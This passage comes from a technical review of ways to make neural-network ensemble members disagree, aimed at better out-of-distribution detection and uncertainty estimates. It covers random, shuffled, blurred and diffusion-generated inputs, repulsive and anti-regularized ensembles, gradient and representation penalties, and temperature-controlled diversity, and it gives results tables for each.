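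Yunis also tried weighting members differently on each token, based on their entropy or their distance from the ensemble's prediction. Weighting by entropy scored 7.69 and weighting by distance scored 7.67, compared with 7.68 for equal weights. Neither measure shows whether an unusual prediction is a useful correction or an error.

Yunis concludes that a way is still needed to find structured subsets of the data that lead to different solutions. UVOTE's rare ages are one such subset. Rarity can be calculated before training, and rare values are often learnable even though an ordinary network fits them poorly. High loss is a less specific signal because ambiguous and mislabelled examples also have it.

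### Comparing the costs

| Scheme | What differs between members | When it is set | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | How often each example appears | Before training | No computation, but each member misses about 37% of the examples |
| AdaBoost | Weight on earlier members' mistakes | After each member | Members must train in sequence |
| EDDE | Weight on the last member's mistakes | After each member | Members train in sequence, but later ones need fewer passes |
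| Winner-takes-all | Which member learns each example | Every batch | Every member must process every example |
| DivE² | Which members learn each example | Every stage | Solving the assignment problem, partly offset by smaller training sets |
| UVOTE | Weight on rare target values | Before training | About 0.01% more parameters per head |
| SharpBalance | Which examples get SAM | During training | About 1% more time than a SAM ensemble |
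| Yunis's token weights | Weight on tokens an earlier member found hard | Every training step | Members train in sequence, with an extra prediction from an earlier member |

The 1% for SharpBalance is the time spent ranking the examples, 0.83 minutes out of 84.5 on CIFAR-10. SAM itself adds much more time, because it computes the gradient twice at each step, which can make training take up to twice as long as ordinary training.

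Training ensemble members in sequence takes longer than training them in parallel, even when the amount of computation is the same. With enough hardware, the six members of a deep ensemble can train at the same time and finish as quickly as one. With AdaBoost or Yunis's token weights, each member can start only after the previous one finishes, so training six takes about six times as long.

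## Can altered or generated inputs replace out-of-distribution data?

Example weights can only change how the members use existing training inputs. Another option is to create new inputs by drawing random numbers, corrupting training images or sampling from a generative model. The members learn the labels of the clean training data while a disagreement loss pushes their predictions apart on the new inputs, which replace the unlabelled OOD images that D-BAT and DivDis need. The ensemble is not meant for random numbers or artificially blurred photographs, so the disagreement must carry over to the unfamiliar inputs that occur in practice.

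### Random inputs

A small ensemble can look certain by accident. Four or five networks sometimes make similar predictions far from any training data, a failure that Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, call uncertainty collapse. Adding members does not always cure it: in a one-dimensional example, even 120 networks agreed too closely in a region without data. Their method, MOD, trains ensembles that predict numbers to

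minimise L_in − γ · L_out

where L_in is the members' average loss on the training data, L_out is the average variance of their predictions on random inputs, and γ sets the strength of disagreement. If four members predict 2, 4, 4 and 6 for a random input, the variance is 2, which lowers the objective by 0.2 when γ is 0.1.

MOD samples its inputs uniformly from all possible values, which Jain and colleagues justify with a worst-case argument. Suppose only four inputs are possible. Uniform sampling gives each a probability of 0.25, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence from any future distribution to the sampling distribution is at most ln 4, or 1.39. If the sampling gave one input a probability of only 0.1, the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.30, for future data containing only that input. Uniform sampling therefore has the smallest worst-case divergence, but that divergence grows quickly with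 the size of the input. It is about 10 for the roughly 32,000 DNA sequences in one of their experiments, and about 17,000 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph.

MOD has three variants. MOD-R gives more weight to random inputs that lie far from the training data. It sums each input's squared distances to the five nearest training examples in the batch, then divides by the largest sum, so sums of 2, 5 and 10 give weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. MOD-Adv moves each random input one step towards lower variance in the ensemble members' predictions, to find places where the members wrongly agree. This can double the training time. MOD-in uses the training inputs instead of random ones, much like negative correlation learning.

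In the DNA experiments, four-member ensembles learned from 300 training sequences to predict how strongly each of 38 proteins binds to a sequence of eight bases. The OOD tests used either the 10% of sequences that bind most strongly or those with over 80% G or C bases. In another experiment, the ensembles learned to predict age from 2,000 photographs of men and were tested on the oldest 10% of people. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on the OOD tests, which is the counterpart of cross-entropy for predicted numbers. Lower values are better, and they can be negative.

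| Method | DNA, strongest binding | DNA, mostly G and C | Age of the oldest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.749 | −0.694 | 1.310 |
| Negative correlation learning | 0.736 | −0.681 | 1.173 |
| MOD-in | 0.733 | −0.695 | 1.263 |
| MOD | 0.715 | −0.701 | 1.129 |
| MOD-R | 0.723 | −0.696 | 1.185 |

MOD did better than a deep ensemble on all three tests without a higher loss on ID data, but the gains were uneven. It beat the deep ensemble on 26 of the 38 proteins for the strongest binders but on only 20 for the sequences rich in G and C. On nine standard regression datasets, it beat the deep ensemble on six and negative correlation learning on four, although a significance test across all nine favoured MOD in both comparisons. MOD-R, which adds weighting by distance, was slightly worse than MOD in every column.

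DNA suits random sampling unusually well because every string of eight bases is a real sequence. About a tenth of uniform draws belong to the held-out group of strong binders, so MOD can spread the members' predictions on test inputs without knowing their labels. Random pixels look like static, and a network could vary its predictions on static without changing them on any photograph. Pagliardini and colleagues raised this problem about OOD inputs that are easy to recognise. MOD still lowered the loss on the age test by 0.18, but negative correlation learning achieved three quarters of that reduction without random inputs.

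### Rearranged training images

Altered training images look more like real inputs. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) applies ensembles to reinforcement learning. It adds noise to training inputs so that they lie near the edge of the data, then trains each ensemble member to differ from a fixed reference model on these inputs.

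Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of input in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*. They put ten linear heads on a frozen image network and penalised the heads for making similar predictions on one of three sets of images: the training images, the training images with their patches shuffled, or real photographs from TinyImageNet. Shuffling destroys the shape of an object but keeps its local colours and textures. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images from photographs of places and of textures. Patches-32 and Patches-16 are two settings of the shuffle.

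| Images used for disagreement | CIFAR-10, places | CIFAR-10, textures | CIFAR-100, places | CIFAR-100, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.911 | 0.899 | 0.788 | 0.856 |
| Training images | 0.447 | 0.420 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Patches-32 | 0.847 | 0.908 | 0.770 | 0.880 |
| Patches-16 | 0.859 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.904 |

When the heads disagreed on the training images, they failed to detect unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the heads disagreed more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

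Steger and colleagues describe shuffled patches as similar in quality to real OOD data. That is nearly true for CIFAR-100 with Patches-16, but on CIFAR-10 the same setting gave a lower AUROC than training without a disagreement loss on five of the six OOD sets they tested. For house numbers, the AUROC was 0.779 rather than 0.926. A shuffled photograph keeps the colours and textures of its class, so heads that learn to disagree on shuffled photographs may also disagree more on ordinary ones.

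Shuffling worked better on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The AUROC for separating ambiguous digits from unfamiliar symbols and clothing rose from 0.962 to as much as 0.991, close to the 0.995 that the heads reached by disagreeing on a related set of real characters. Shuffling also reduced calibration error on CIFAR-10's ordinary test images from 0.010 to 0.006.

### Blurred satellite images

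In August 2026, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* tested blur on a classifier of satellite images. It uses spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses and can run on low-power hardware. Five small heads share each frozen network. During training, every image has a 30% chance of being blurred, by averaging over squares 5 to 11 pixels wide in a 64-pixel image. The heads learn the labels of the clean images only, and the objective is

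L = label loss on clean images − 0.3 × disagreement on blurred images

The disagreement term is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each head's prediction to the mean prediction. This equals the heads' mutual information, so training directly raises one of the scores the study later uses to detect unfamiliar images.

The researchers chose blur by measuring how an ordinary ensemble of five networks responded to nine alterations of EuroSAT, their satellite training set. The entropy of the averaged prediction was 0.08 on clean images, 0.10 after a quarter turn and 0.17 with a square cut out. It rose to 0.65 with added noise and 0.75 with the strongest blur. They preferred blur to noise partly because it keeps the coarse layout of a scene. Oddly, this choice favours inputs on which ordinary networks already disagree, whereas MOD-Adv searches for inputs on which the members agree when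 they should not.

The next table gives the AUROC for telling EuroSAT images apart from two collections of aerial photographs, UCM and AID, using the highest averaged probability as the score.

| Ensemble | Full networks | Transformer, UCM | Transformer, AID | Convolutional, UCM | Convolutional, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.895 | 0.906 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
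| Heads trained on labels only | 3 | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.926 |
| Heads that disagree on blur | 1 | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| Heads that disagree on blur | 3 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.921 | 0.931 |

Three networks whose heads disagree on blurred inputs beat a deep ensemble of five networks, with 38% fewer parameters. Their classification accuracy was 98.3% with the transformer and 98.5% with the convolutional network, within 0.14 percentage points of the deep ensembles. A single transformer with five such heads matched the deep ensemble on both collections. The gains with the convolutional network were much smaller.

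The most relevant comparison is with heads trained only on labels, but the two sets of heads differ in more than the disagreement term. Each label-only head learns from every image in its own random order, whereas the disagreeing heads share batches and skip the labels of blurred images. A useful control would train the heads to be uncertain about blurred images without disagreeing. If this worked equally well, low confidence would explain the gains and diversity would be unnecessary.

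The ablations cast some doubt on the importance of the disagreement term for the convolutional network. The researchers tried two to seven heads and weights on the term from 0.1 to 0.5, and measured the share of UCM images that the detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar images. All 30 combinations missed between 36.9% and 40.5%, with standard deviations of about 3 to 6 points. With five heads, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made no clear difference, as the miss rate was 37.9% at the lower weight and 36.9% at the higher. No ablation replaced blur with another corruption, so it is unclear whether noise or shuffled patches would have worked as well.

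Heads with a higher AUROC sometimes missed more unfamiliar images at that threshold. With mutual information as the score, the convolutional network's disagreeing heads had an AUROC of 0.906 on land types that resemble EuroSAT's classes, slightly above the 0.897 for heads trained on labels only. But the disagreeing heads missed 39.5% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 36.0% for the label-only heads and 31.2% for the deep ensemble.

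### Altered inputs that keep their labels

Some methods use altered inputs to create diversity without a disagreement loss. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains the members on different strengths of corruption or adversarial perturbation (a small change to an input that raises the network's loss) and keeps the original labels. *MixMo* (2021) mixes two images and trains two subnetworks inside one network to classify one image each. Mixing by patches more often, instead of blending the images smoothly, made the subnetworks' errors differ more. Their individual accuracy peaked when about 60% of the mixing used patches, and the ensemble did best at 50% to 60%.

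Generated text had a weaker effect in *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which pairs a small language model with a large one to find unsupported statements in descriptions of images. The large model wrote extra training examples for the small one to make their errors differ. The two models disagreed on 28.9% of 140,565 tokens before this change and only 30.1% after it. Training one model on labelled examples written by the other may do little to make their predictions differ.

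### Images from a half-trained generator

A generative model might produce an image of a cow on sand even if every cow in the training set stands on grass, which blurring or shuffling an image cannot do. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. The paper's method, DiffDiv, trains the diffusion model on the classifier's training set, generates 3,000 unlabelled images without filtering them, and trains the ensemble to disagree on those images.

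The training sets were made as difficult as possible by having every cue match the label perfectly. In ColorDSprites, a set of simple drawings, the cues are colour, orientation, size and shape. The other two sets contain faces, and the cues are ethnicity, gender and age in UTKFace, and pale skin and an oval face in CelebA. An ordinary classifier could use any of these cues, but it always relied on colour in ColorDSprites, ethnicity in UTKFace and pale skin in CelebA.

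On ColorDSprites, Scimeca and colleagues found that the diffusion model passes through three stages during training. In the first, many of its images count as new combinations of cues, but they look little like the data. In the second, which they call originative, the images look more realistic and some still combine cues in new ways, such as a familiar shape in a colour it never had in the training data. In the last, the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly, including the correlations between cues, and the new combinations largely disappear. The model probably learns what the colours and shapes look like before it learns which ones always occur together.

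Each ensemble had 100 ResNet18 networks, and the experiments tested five disagreement losses. The table compares results from generated images with results from real images in which the cues conflict, using the loss that rewards absolute distance from the ensemble's mean prediction. A network counts as avoiding the main cue if it scores higher on a test of some other cue. Accuracy is the networks' average on new images in which all the cues still match.

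| Dataset and main cue | Avoid it, real images | Avoid it, generated images | Accuracy, no disagreement | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites, colour | 9% | 11% | 100% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 92.0% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 14% | 8% | 85.7% | 72.4% | 65.9% |

DiffDiv produced networks that rely on something other than the main cue, while no network trained without a disagreement loss did so. This improves on reweighting, which cannot help when the cues match on every training image. Generated images did about as well as real ones on the drawings but clearly worse on the faces. Scimeca and colleagues report that the diversity measured with generated images was almost always within 5% of that with real images. The gap in the table suggests that similar amounts of disagreement can lead networks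 to a new cue at different rates.

The networks' accuracy fell by 10 to 22 percentage points on average. On CelebA, where guessing would give about 50%, it fell to 65.9%. Accuracy on the cues that the networks had previously ignored rose by only 1.3 to 3.6 points with this loss function. Adapting DivDis's mutual information loss preserved more accuracy on ColorDSprites and CelebA, but only 6%, 2% and 0% of the networks on the three datasets avoided the main cue.

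Dropping weak networks recovered some of the lost accuracy, raising the average from 78.4% to 86.1% on ColorDSprites and from 65.9% to 73.7% on CelebA. But the selection kept every network that avoided the main cue, and identifying those networks requires test images in which the cues conflict.

### What counts as having no OOD data

DiffDiv also needs such images before that point. Scimeca and colleagues set the strength of disagreement by training on real images with conflicting cues and measuring diversity on more of them. They used a classifier trained on every combination of cues to identify the middle stage on ColorDSprites. They suggest that a user could instead look for the stage where ensemble diversity is high and accuracy has fallen little, which gave the same stage in their experiments. But the published results still depend on OOD data for tuning, even though the final ensembles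 are never trained to disagree on real OOD images.

A stricter standard requires that every step, including the choice of settings, be possible with only the training set. MOD meets this standard because Jain and colleagues choose γ by the loss on held-out ID data, recommending the largest value that does not make this loss worse. The blur method comes close, because its researchers compared corruptions only on EuroSAT images.

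Each choice of altered or generated input relies on human judgement about the task, even if it needs no extra data. For example, someone who shuffles an image's patches assumes that shape, not local texture, should decide the class. This assumption is sensible for animals but could be wrong for microscope images of tissue, where small patches may be enough for a diagnosis. The ensemble members would then learn to disagree on images that still have a correct answer.

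| Inputs for disagreement | Assumption about future inputs | What the method needs besides the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | Any combination of values may occur | The possible range of each value |
| Shuffled patches | Local colour and texture should not settle the class | A judgement about what identifies a class |
| Blurred images | Heads that differ on blur also differ on unfamiliar scenes | A list of corruptions to choose from |
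| Half-trained diffusion model | Familiar cues will occur in new combinations | As tested, real images with conflicting cues |

A pretrained generator brings in outside data more directly. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, distinguish generators trained only on the classifier's training set from text-to-image models trained on huge outside collections. They cite earlier work in which real images retrieved from those collections helped a classifier at least as much as generated ones did. A text-to-image model can draw a cow on sand, probably because its training images included one, so using it to make ensemble members disagree would be another way of using OOD data. Pretrained classifiers, including SED's backbone, raise the same issue.

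Kua and Song study generated images as extra labelled examples for training a single classifier. Their results suggest that such images help most when they are hard to tell from real ones and the classifier still has room to improve. DiffDiv has nearly the opposite requirements, because it uses generated images to make ensemble members disagree. A perfect copy of the training distribution is useless for this, since cues that match in the training set would also match in the copy. DiffDiv depends on the generator making mistakes, and only those that recombine cues while keeping them recognisable are useful.

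Generated inputs stop being useful if they are too close to the training data, because disagreement then conflicts with the labels, as it did for Steger and colleagues on unaltered images. They also stop being useful if they are too far from it, because the ensemble members can learn to disagree on artificial inputs alone. Even inputs between these extremes may not vary in the ways that matter in use. Steger and colleagues acknowledge that their disagreement loss will not help if its inputs don't cover the conditions in which people use the model, and nobody can check that coverage from the training set alone.

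## Can models be made different through their weights, features or training settings?

Choosing altered or generated inputs means guessing which unfamiliar inputs will occur in practice. Some methods avoid this guess by making the ensemble members differ in their weights, the features they compute or how they train. This is meant to make their predictions differ wherever the training data don't determine the answer.

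Weights are the easiest thing to change, but two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network's output is 2h₁ + 3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the values of two hidden units. If the units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the output becomes 3h₂ + 2h₁, which is equal for every input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) explains that this holds for any reordering of the units within a hidden layer. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, so there are a huge number of ways to make two networks' weights differ without changing any prediction.

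*Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) tested a penalty on members whose weights point in similar directions. The penalty did not improve deep ensembles, but it helped BatchEnsemble on shifted data. BatchEnsemble saves memory and computation by having its members share one set of weights, which each member rescales slightly. Zamyatin and colleagues found that, without such a penalty, four BatchEnsemble members trained on handwritten digits had almost identical weights and almost never disagreed. The penalty probably helped BatchEnsemble because members that share units cannot reorder them separately, which would change their weights but not their predictions. Moving their weights apart is therefore more likely to change what they predict.

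### Repulsion between members

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes nearby members apart during training. They measure the closeness of two members by

k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp( −‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / h )

where w is the list of a member's weights and h sets the range of the force. Each training step then moves member i in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

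The first part is ordinary training towards weights that are plausible given the data, and the second is the repulsion. For two members with one weight each and h = 1, the repulsion is 0.20 when the weights are 0.2 apart, 0.54 when they are 1 apart and less than 0.001 when they are 3 apart.

D'Angelo and Fortuin show that with this exact form of repulsion, an infinitely large ensemble would match the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that are plausible given the data and prior assumptions. An ensemble of five is far from that limit. Repulsion based on the distance between weights also has the reordering problem. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), a set of lecture notes, points out that this force has no effect on two reordered copies of one function, and recommends repulsion between the networks' outputs instead.

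D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between ensemble members. On a one-dimensional problem, repelling their outputs came closer to a reference Bayesian solution than repelling their weights, which left the ensemble too certain in the gaps between data points. But they compare the outputs on batches of training inputs, where disagreement conflicts with the labels. Steger and colleagues found that disagreement on training inputs made out-of-distribution detection worse.

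### Large weights where the data are silent

Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE) make no comparison between members at all. Most training methods keep weights small, but de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, make them as large as the training data allow. Each member minimises

L(θ) − λ × average over k of log θₖ²

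where L is the training loss and θₖ is one of the network's weights. Here λ is a switch: it is 1 while the loss is at or below a threshold τ, and 0 while the loss is above it. The weights therefore grow until the fit deteriorates, then training repairs the fit, and the cycle repeats. In the main tests, de Mathelin and colleagues set τ to 1.25 times a deep ensemble's validation loss, so the method needs no OOD data for tuning.

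The growth goes mostly into weights that matter little for the training data. For a linear model, under some simplifying assumptions, de Mathelin and colleagues prove that the variance of weight k across members is

max( c / sₖ² − θₖ*², 0 )

where sₖ² is the average squared value of the feature that the weight multiplies, θₖ* is the weight's best value, and c grows with τ. Suppose that one feature has a typical size of 1 in training and another a typical size of 0.1, that both best weights are zero, and that c is 0.1. The variances are then 0.1 for the first weight and 10 for the second. On a typical training input, the variance of the predictions is 0.1 × 1² + 10 × 0.1², or 0.2. If the second feature rises to 1, it jumps to 10.1.

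In a deep network, the same argument applies to hidden units that the training data barely activate. The weights on these units are large and differ between ensemble members, so the members' predictions diverge when an unfamiliar input strongly activates one of the units. The logarithm spreads the growth across many weights. If the term rewarded squared weights instead, all the extra variance would go to the feature that varies least, and the ensemble would miss changes in any other feature.

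This mechanism works better for inputs with unusual features than for new combinations of familiar ones. A cow on sand may activate only units that cows on grass and camels on sand already activated strongly during training, so the mechanism would do little to make the ensemble members disagree about it.

The main test was counting vehicles in traffic camera images. Five small networks took features from a pretrained image network as input. The shifted images came from new cameras, showed a large bus blocking the view, or were taken with water drops on the lens. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

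| Method | New cameras | Large bus | Water drops | Familiar cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6.04 | 3.66 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| Negative correlation learning | 5.97 | 4.02 | 2.30 | 1.04 |
| MOD (random inputs) | 6.24 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 5.05 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 1.06 |
| DARE | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.33 | 1.18 |

DARE did much better than the other methods on new cameras and large buses, but slightly worse on familiar cameras. Its likelihood was no better with water drops, although its calibration error there fell from 0.12 to 0.07. Repulsion helped only with new cameras.

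DARE failed when de Mathelin and colleagues applied it directly to classification, because a classifier's last step, the softmax, turns large outputs into high confidence. Convolutional layers also have fewer weights to enlarge. The team therefore removed the softmax, trained with squared error and, for CIFAR-10, used fully connected members on top of a pretrained network. They measured uncertainty as the distance between the outputs and a perfect answer for the predicted class. The table gives the AUROC for two training sets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

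| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Clothing, CIFAR-10 | Clothing, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.909 | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.627 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.709 |
| Deep ensemble, squared error | 0.859 | 0.777 | 0.965 | 0.930 |
| DARE | 0.926 | 0.827 | 0.977 | 0.974 |

Most of the large gain on clothing came from the squared error and its new score, not from larger weights. An ordinary ensemble with those two changes reached 0.930 on digits, and DARE added 0.044. On CIFAR-10 the larger weights helped more, but they only partly offset the drop in CIFAR-100 detection that squared error caused. The score would also rise if every member gave the same strange output, so these results do not isolate the effect of diversity. Testing a single DARE network would show how much the ensemble adds.

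### Different input gradients

Ross and colleagues look at how members respond to small changes in an input. A network's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each input value rose slightly. Their method, local independence training, penalises members whose gradients lie along the same line:

L = sum over i of label lossᵢ + λ × sum over pairs of the average cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ)

If one classifier responds only to the first of two inputs, its gradient is (1, 0). The penalty is 0 for a second classifier with gradient (0, 1), 0.5 for one with (1, 1), and the maximum of 1 for one with (−1, 0), because it still depends on the same input. Two members can have perpendicular gradients and still classify every training example correctly, so the penalty conflicts with the labels much less than a disagreement loss does. In the toy data with gaps, where negative correlation learning had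 failed, the penalty produced clearly different boundaries even at low λ.

Ross and colleagues then tested networks with one hidden layer on five standard datasets. In a harder version of each task, they trained on the half of the data closest to the centre and tested on the outer half. The table shows the chance that the ensemble ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Random split, random starts | Random split, gradient penalty | Outer half, random starts | Outer half, negative correlation | Outer half, gradient penalty |
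|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The gradient penalty helped substantially on the outer half of two datasets and made little difference elsewhere. Ross and colleagues chose λ and the ensemble size using validation data that also came from the outer half. Every method had this advantage, but someone without shifted data would have to choose these settings another way.

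Two members can also have perpendicular gradients and still share a cue. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves that a classifier that ignores the first member's cue may not have the lowest gradient penalty. Suppose the first input value is colour plus shape and the second is shape alone. A colour classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its gradient is (1, −1). A shape classifier has the gradient (0, 1) and a penalty of 0.5. A classifier with the gradient (1, 1) has a penalty of zero, but it computes colour plus twice the shape, so it still depends on colour. Images mix cues across pixels in far more complicated ways than this.

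### Blocking the directions that earlier members used

Yunis returns to the weights but looks for the parts that matter most. Any weight matrix splits into directions ordered by strength, through a calculation called the singular value decomposition, and a trained network depends mainly on the strongest ones. After training one network, Yunis takes the three strongest input directions of each matrix, adds them to a list V, and trains a new network that may not use them. At every step, training changes the gradient to

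∇W(I − VVᵀ)

which removes any part that lies along a listed direction, and does the same to the weights. If the listed direction is (1, 0), for example, a gradient of (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0, 0.3).

The first test used joined digit-and-vehicle images like those used by Benoit and colleagues. Ordinary networks ignore the vehicle in these images. In the early rounds, swapping the digits in the test images produced nearly 100% error, and swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced more than 60% error. Ordinary validation error also rose, since vehicles are harder to recognise than digits.

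This result is notable because the method used no OOD data and the training set contained none of the exceptions that reweighting needs. The matrix structure was essential. When Yunis flattened the directions and gradients into long vectors, later networks still ignored the vehicles, probably because vectors with so many entries can be perpendicular without differing meaningfully.

The method did not clearly carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet18 ensembles on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their combined features to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. The accuracy of this linear probe measures how much useful information the features contain.

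| Networks | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Random starts | 29.8% |
| Blocked weight directions | 30.4% |
| Penalty on similar representations | 35.7% |

Ensembles made by blocking directions did about as well as ensembles made from random starts, and their members' features were about as similar to one another. Yunis suspects that each new network rediscovered the same features in a different order. But the blocked networks all began from the same initial weights, so blocking created roughly as much diversity as random starts.

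### Penalising similar representations

The last row of the table uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that is unaffected by reordering a network's neurons. CKA compares which examples two networks treat as similar. Given pictures of a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand, a network that represents animals places the two cows close together, while one that represents backgrounds places the two sand pictures close together. CKA is 1 when both networks have the same pattern of similarities and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Yunis trains the ensemble members one at a time and adds to each new member's loss its CKA with a randomly chosen earlier member, averaged over several middle layers.

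The 5.9-point gain in probe accuracy is far larger than the variation between runs, which was under half a point. However, Yunis reports the best of several settings, and the probe learns from CIFAR-100 labels. The experiment therefore shows that the features contain more usable information, but it does not show that averaging the members' own predictions would be more accurate.

In the language models described earlier, the same penalty did not help. Cross-entropy on Wikipedia was 7.69, against 7.68 for random starts, and four variations scored between 7.69 and 7.72. The penalty made the members' representations more different, but the gradients of their task loss stayed as similar as before. In the image networks, it changed both. Yunis concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty by rearranging their internal representations while still using them in much the same way. The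 suggested reason is that predicting text takes up most of a model's capacity, which leaves little room for a different solution. Simple reordering does not affect CKA, but later layers can still undo more complicated changes that do.

### Richer features still need a good final layer

*Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DOREEN, a method that penalises repeated features both within each network and between networks. It measures repetition using the determinant of a table of similarities between features, which is larger when there is less repetition. For two features, the determinant is 1 if their similarity is 0 and 0.19 if it is 0.9. The networks train together, and a new final layer then uses all their features.

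How the final layer was trained mattered more than the added diversity. On a set of coloured digits where colour is a misleading cue, an ordinarily trained final layer scored 12.4% with standard features and 17.7% with DOREEN's, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training the final layer with V-REx, a method designed to find cues that work across several sets of training data, raised these scores to 66.0% and 69.6%. Both sets therefore included the features needed to recognise shape, but the ordinarily trained layer still relied on colour.

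With V-REx, a deep ensemble's features scored 65.4%, and a method that only discourages repetition inside one network scored 68.8%. Also making the networks differ from one another added less than a point, which is within the noise. DOREEN improved results on three realistic datasets. On tumour images from new hospitals, for example, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.9%. But in that test, the final layer was trained on a validation set in which the misleading correlations no longer held, so the complete procedure depends on OOD data.

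### Varied settings

Members can also differ without any extra loss term. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, combine networks that differ in both training settings and random starts. They search over settings at random, repeat the search from several starts, and build the ensemble from the results. The resulting "hyper-deep ensembles" improved on deep ensembles with four kinds of network, from a simple fully connected one to a large image network. A setting such as the penalty on large weights changes which solutions training favors, whereas a random seed only changes where training begins. However, the search trains many networks that the ensemble may never use.

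Ensemble members can also have different architectures. A convolutional network and a transformer cannot be reordered copies of each other, but they may still learn the same cue.

### A temperature for diversity

In July 2026, Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, introduced a way to set the amount of diversity during training. Their members share nearly all of one network. Each has its own final layer and its own scales in the normalisation layers, which standardise the features and then multiply each by a number. The method keeps that number between 0 and 1, so it acts as the importance of a feature to a member. For each feature, the training loss adds

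λ × sum over m of log qₘ, where qₘ = exp(sₘ/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)

Here sₘ is the feature's importance to member m, and the temperature τ controls how strongly features are divided among the members. If two members both give a feature an importance of 0.5, the sum is −1.39 at any temperature. If the importances move to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum falls to −8.00 at τ = 0.1 but only to −1.54 at τ = 1. A low temperature therefore pushes each feature towards being important to only one member, while a high temperature leaves it shared.

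Because the members share their units, the units' importances can be compared directly across members, without the reordering problem. When Şuteu and Şerban varied the temperature τ on CIFAR-100, more similar importances went with a smaller gap between average member loss and ensemble loss, with correlations of −0.83 to −0.97. Varying τ also traded accuracy against calibration, and the best balance came at an intermediate temperature rather than at maximum diversity.

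The added loss's contribution is less clear. At a fixed temperature τ, changing λ by a factor of 1,000 left a ResNet-50's accuracy between 80.6% and 80.9%. Şuteu and Şerban take this as evidence that τ alone determines the outcome. But by their derivation, raising τ mainly weakens the same push that λ multiplies, so it is odd that only τ matters. They report no run with λ = 0, which would show how much diversity comes from the random initial scales and separate final layers.

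The method also works on pretrained networks. The table compares four-member ensembles built from a pretrained vision transformer. The last two columns give the AUROC for unfamiliar images, first for those similar to the training data and then for those very different from it.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Similar | Very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 92.8% | 0.042 | 0.928 | 0.803 |
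| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 93.1% | 0.029 | 0.931 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-100 | Normalisation method | 93.1% | 0.015 | 0.931 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 82.1% | 0.041 | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 83.7% | 0.013 | 0.802 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet | Normalisation method | 82.3% | 0.011 | 0.780 | 0.892 |

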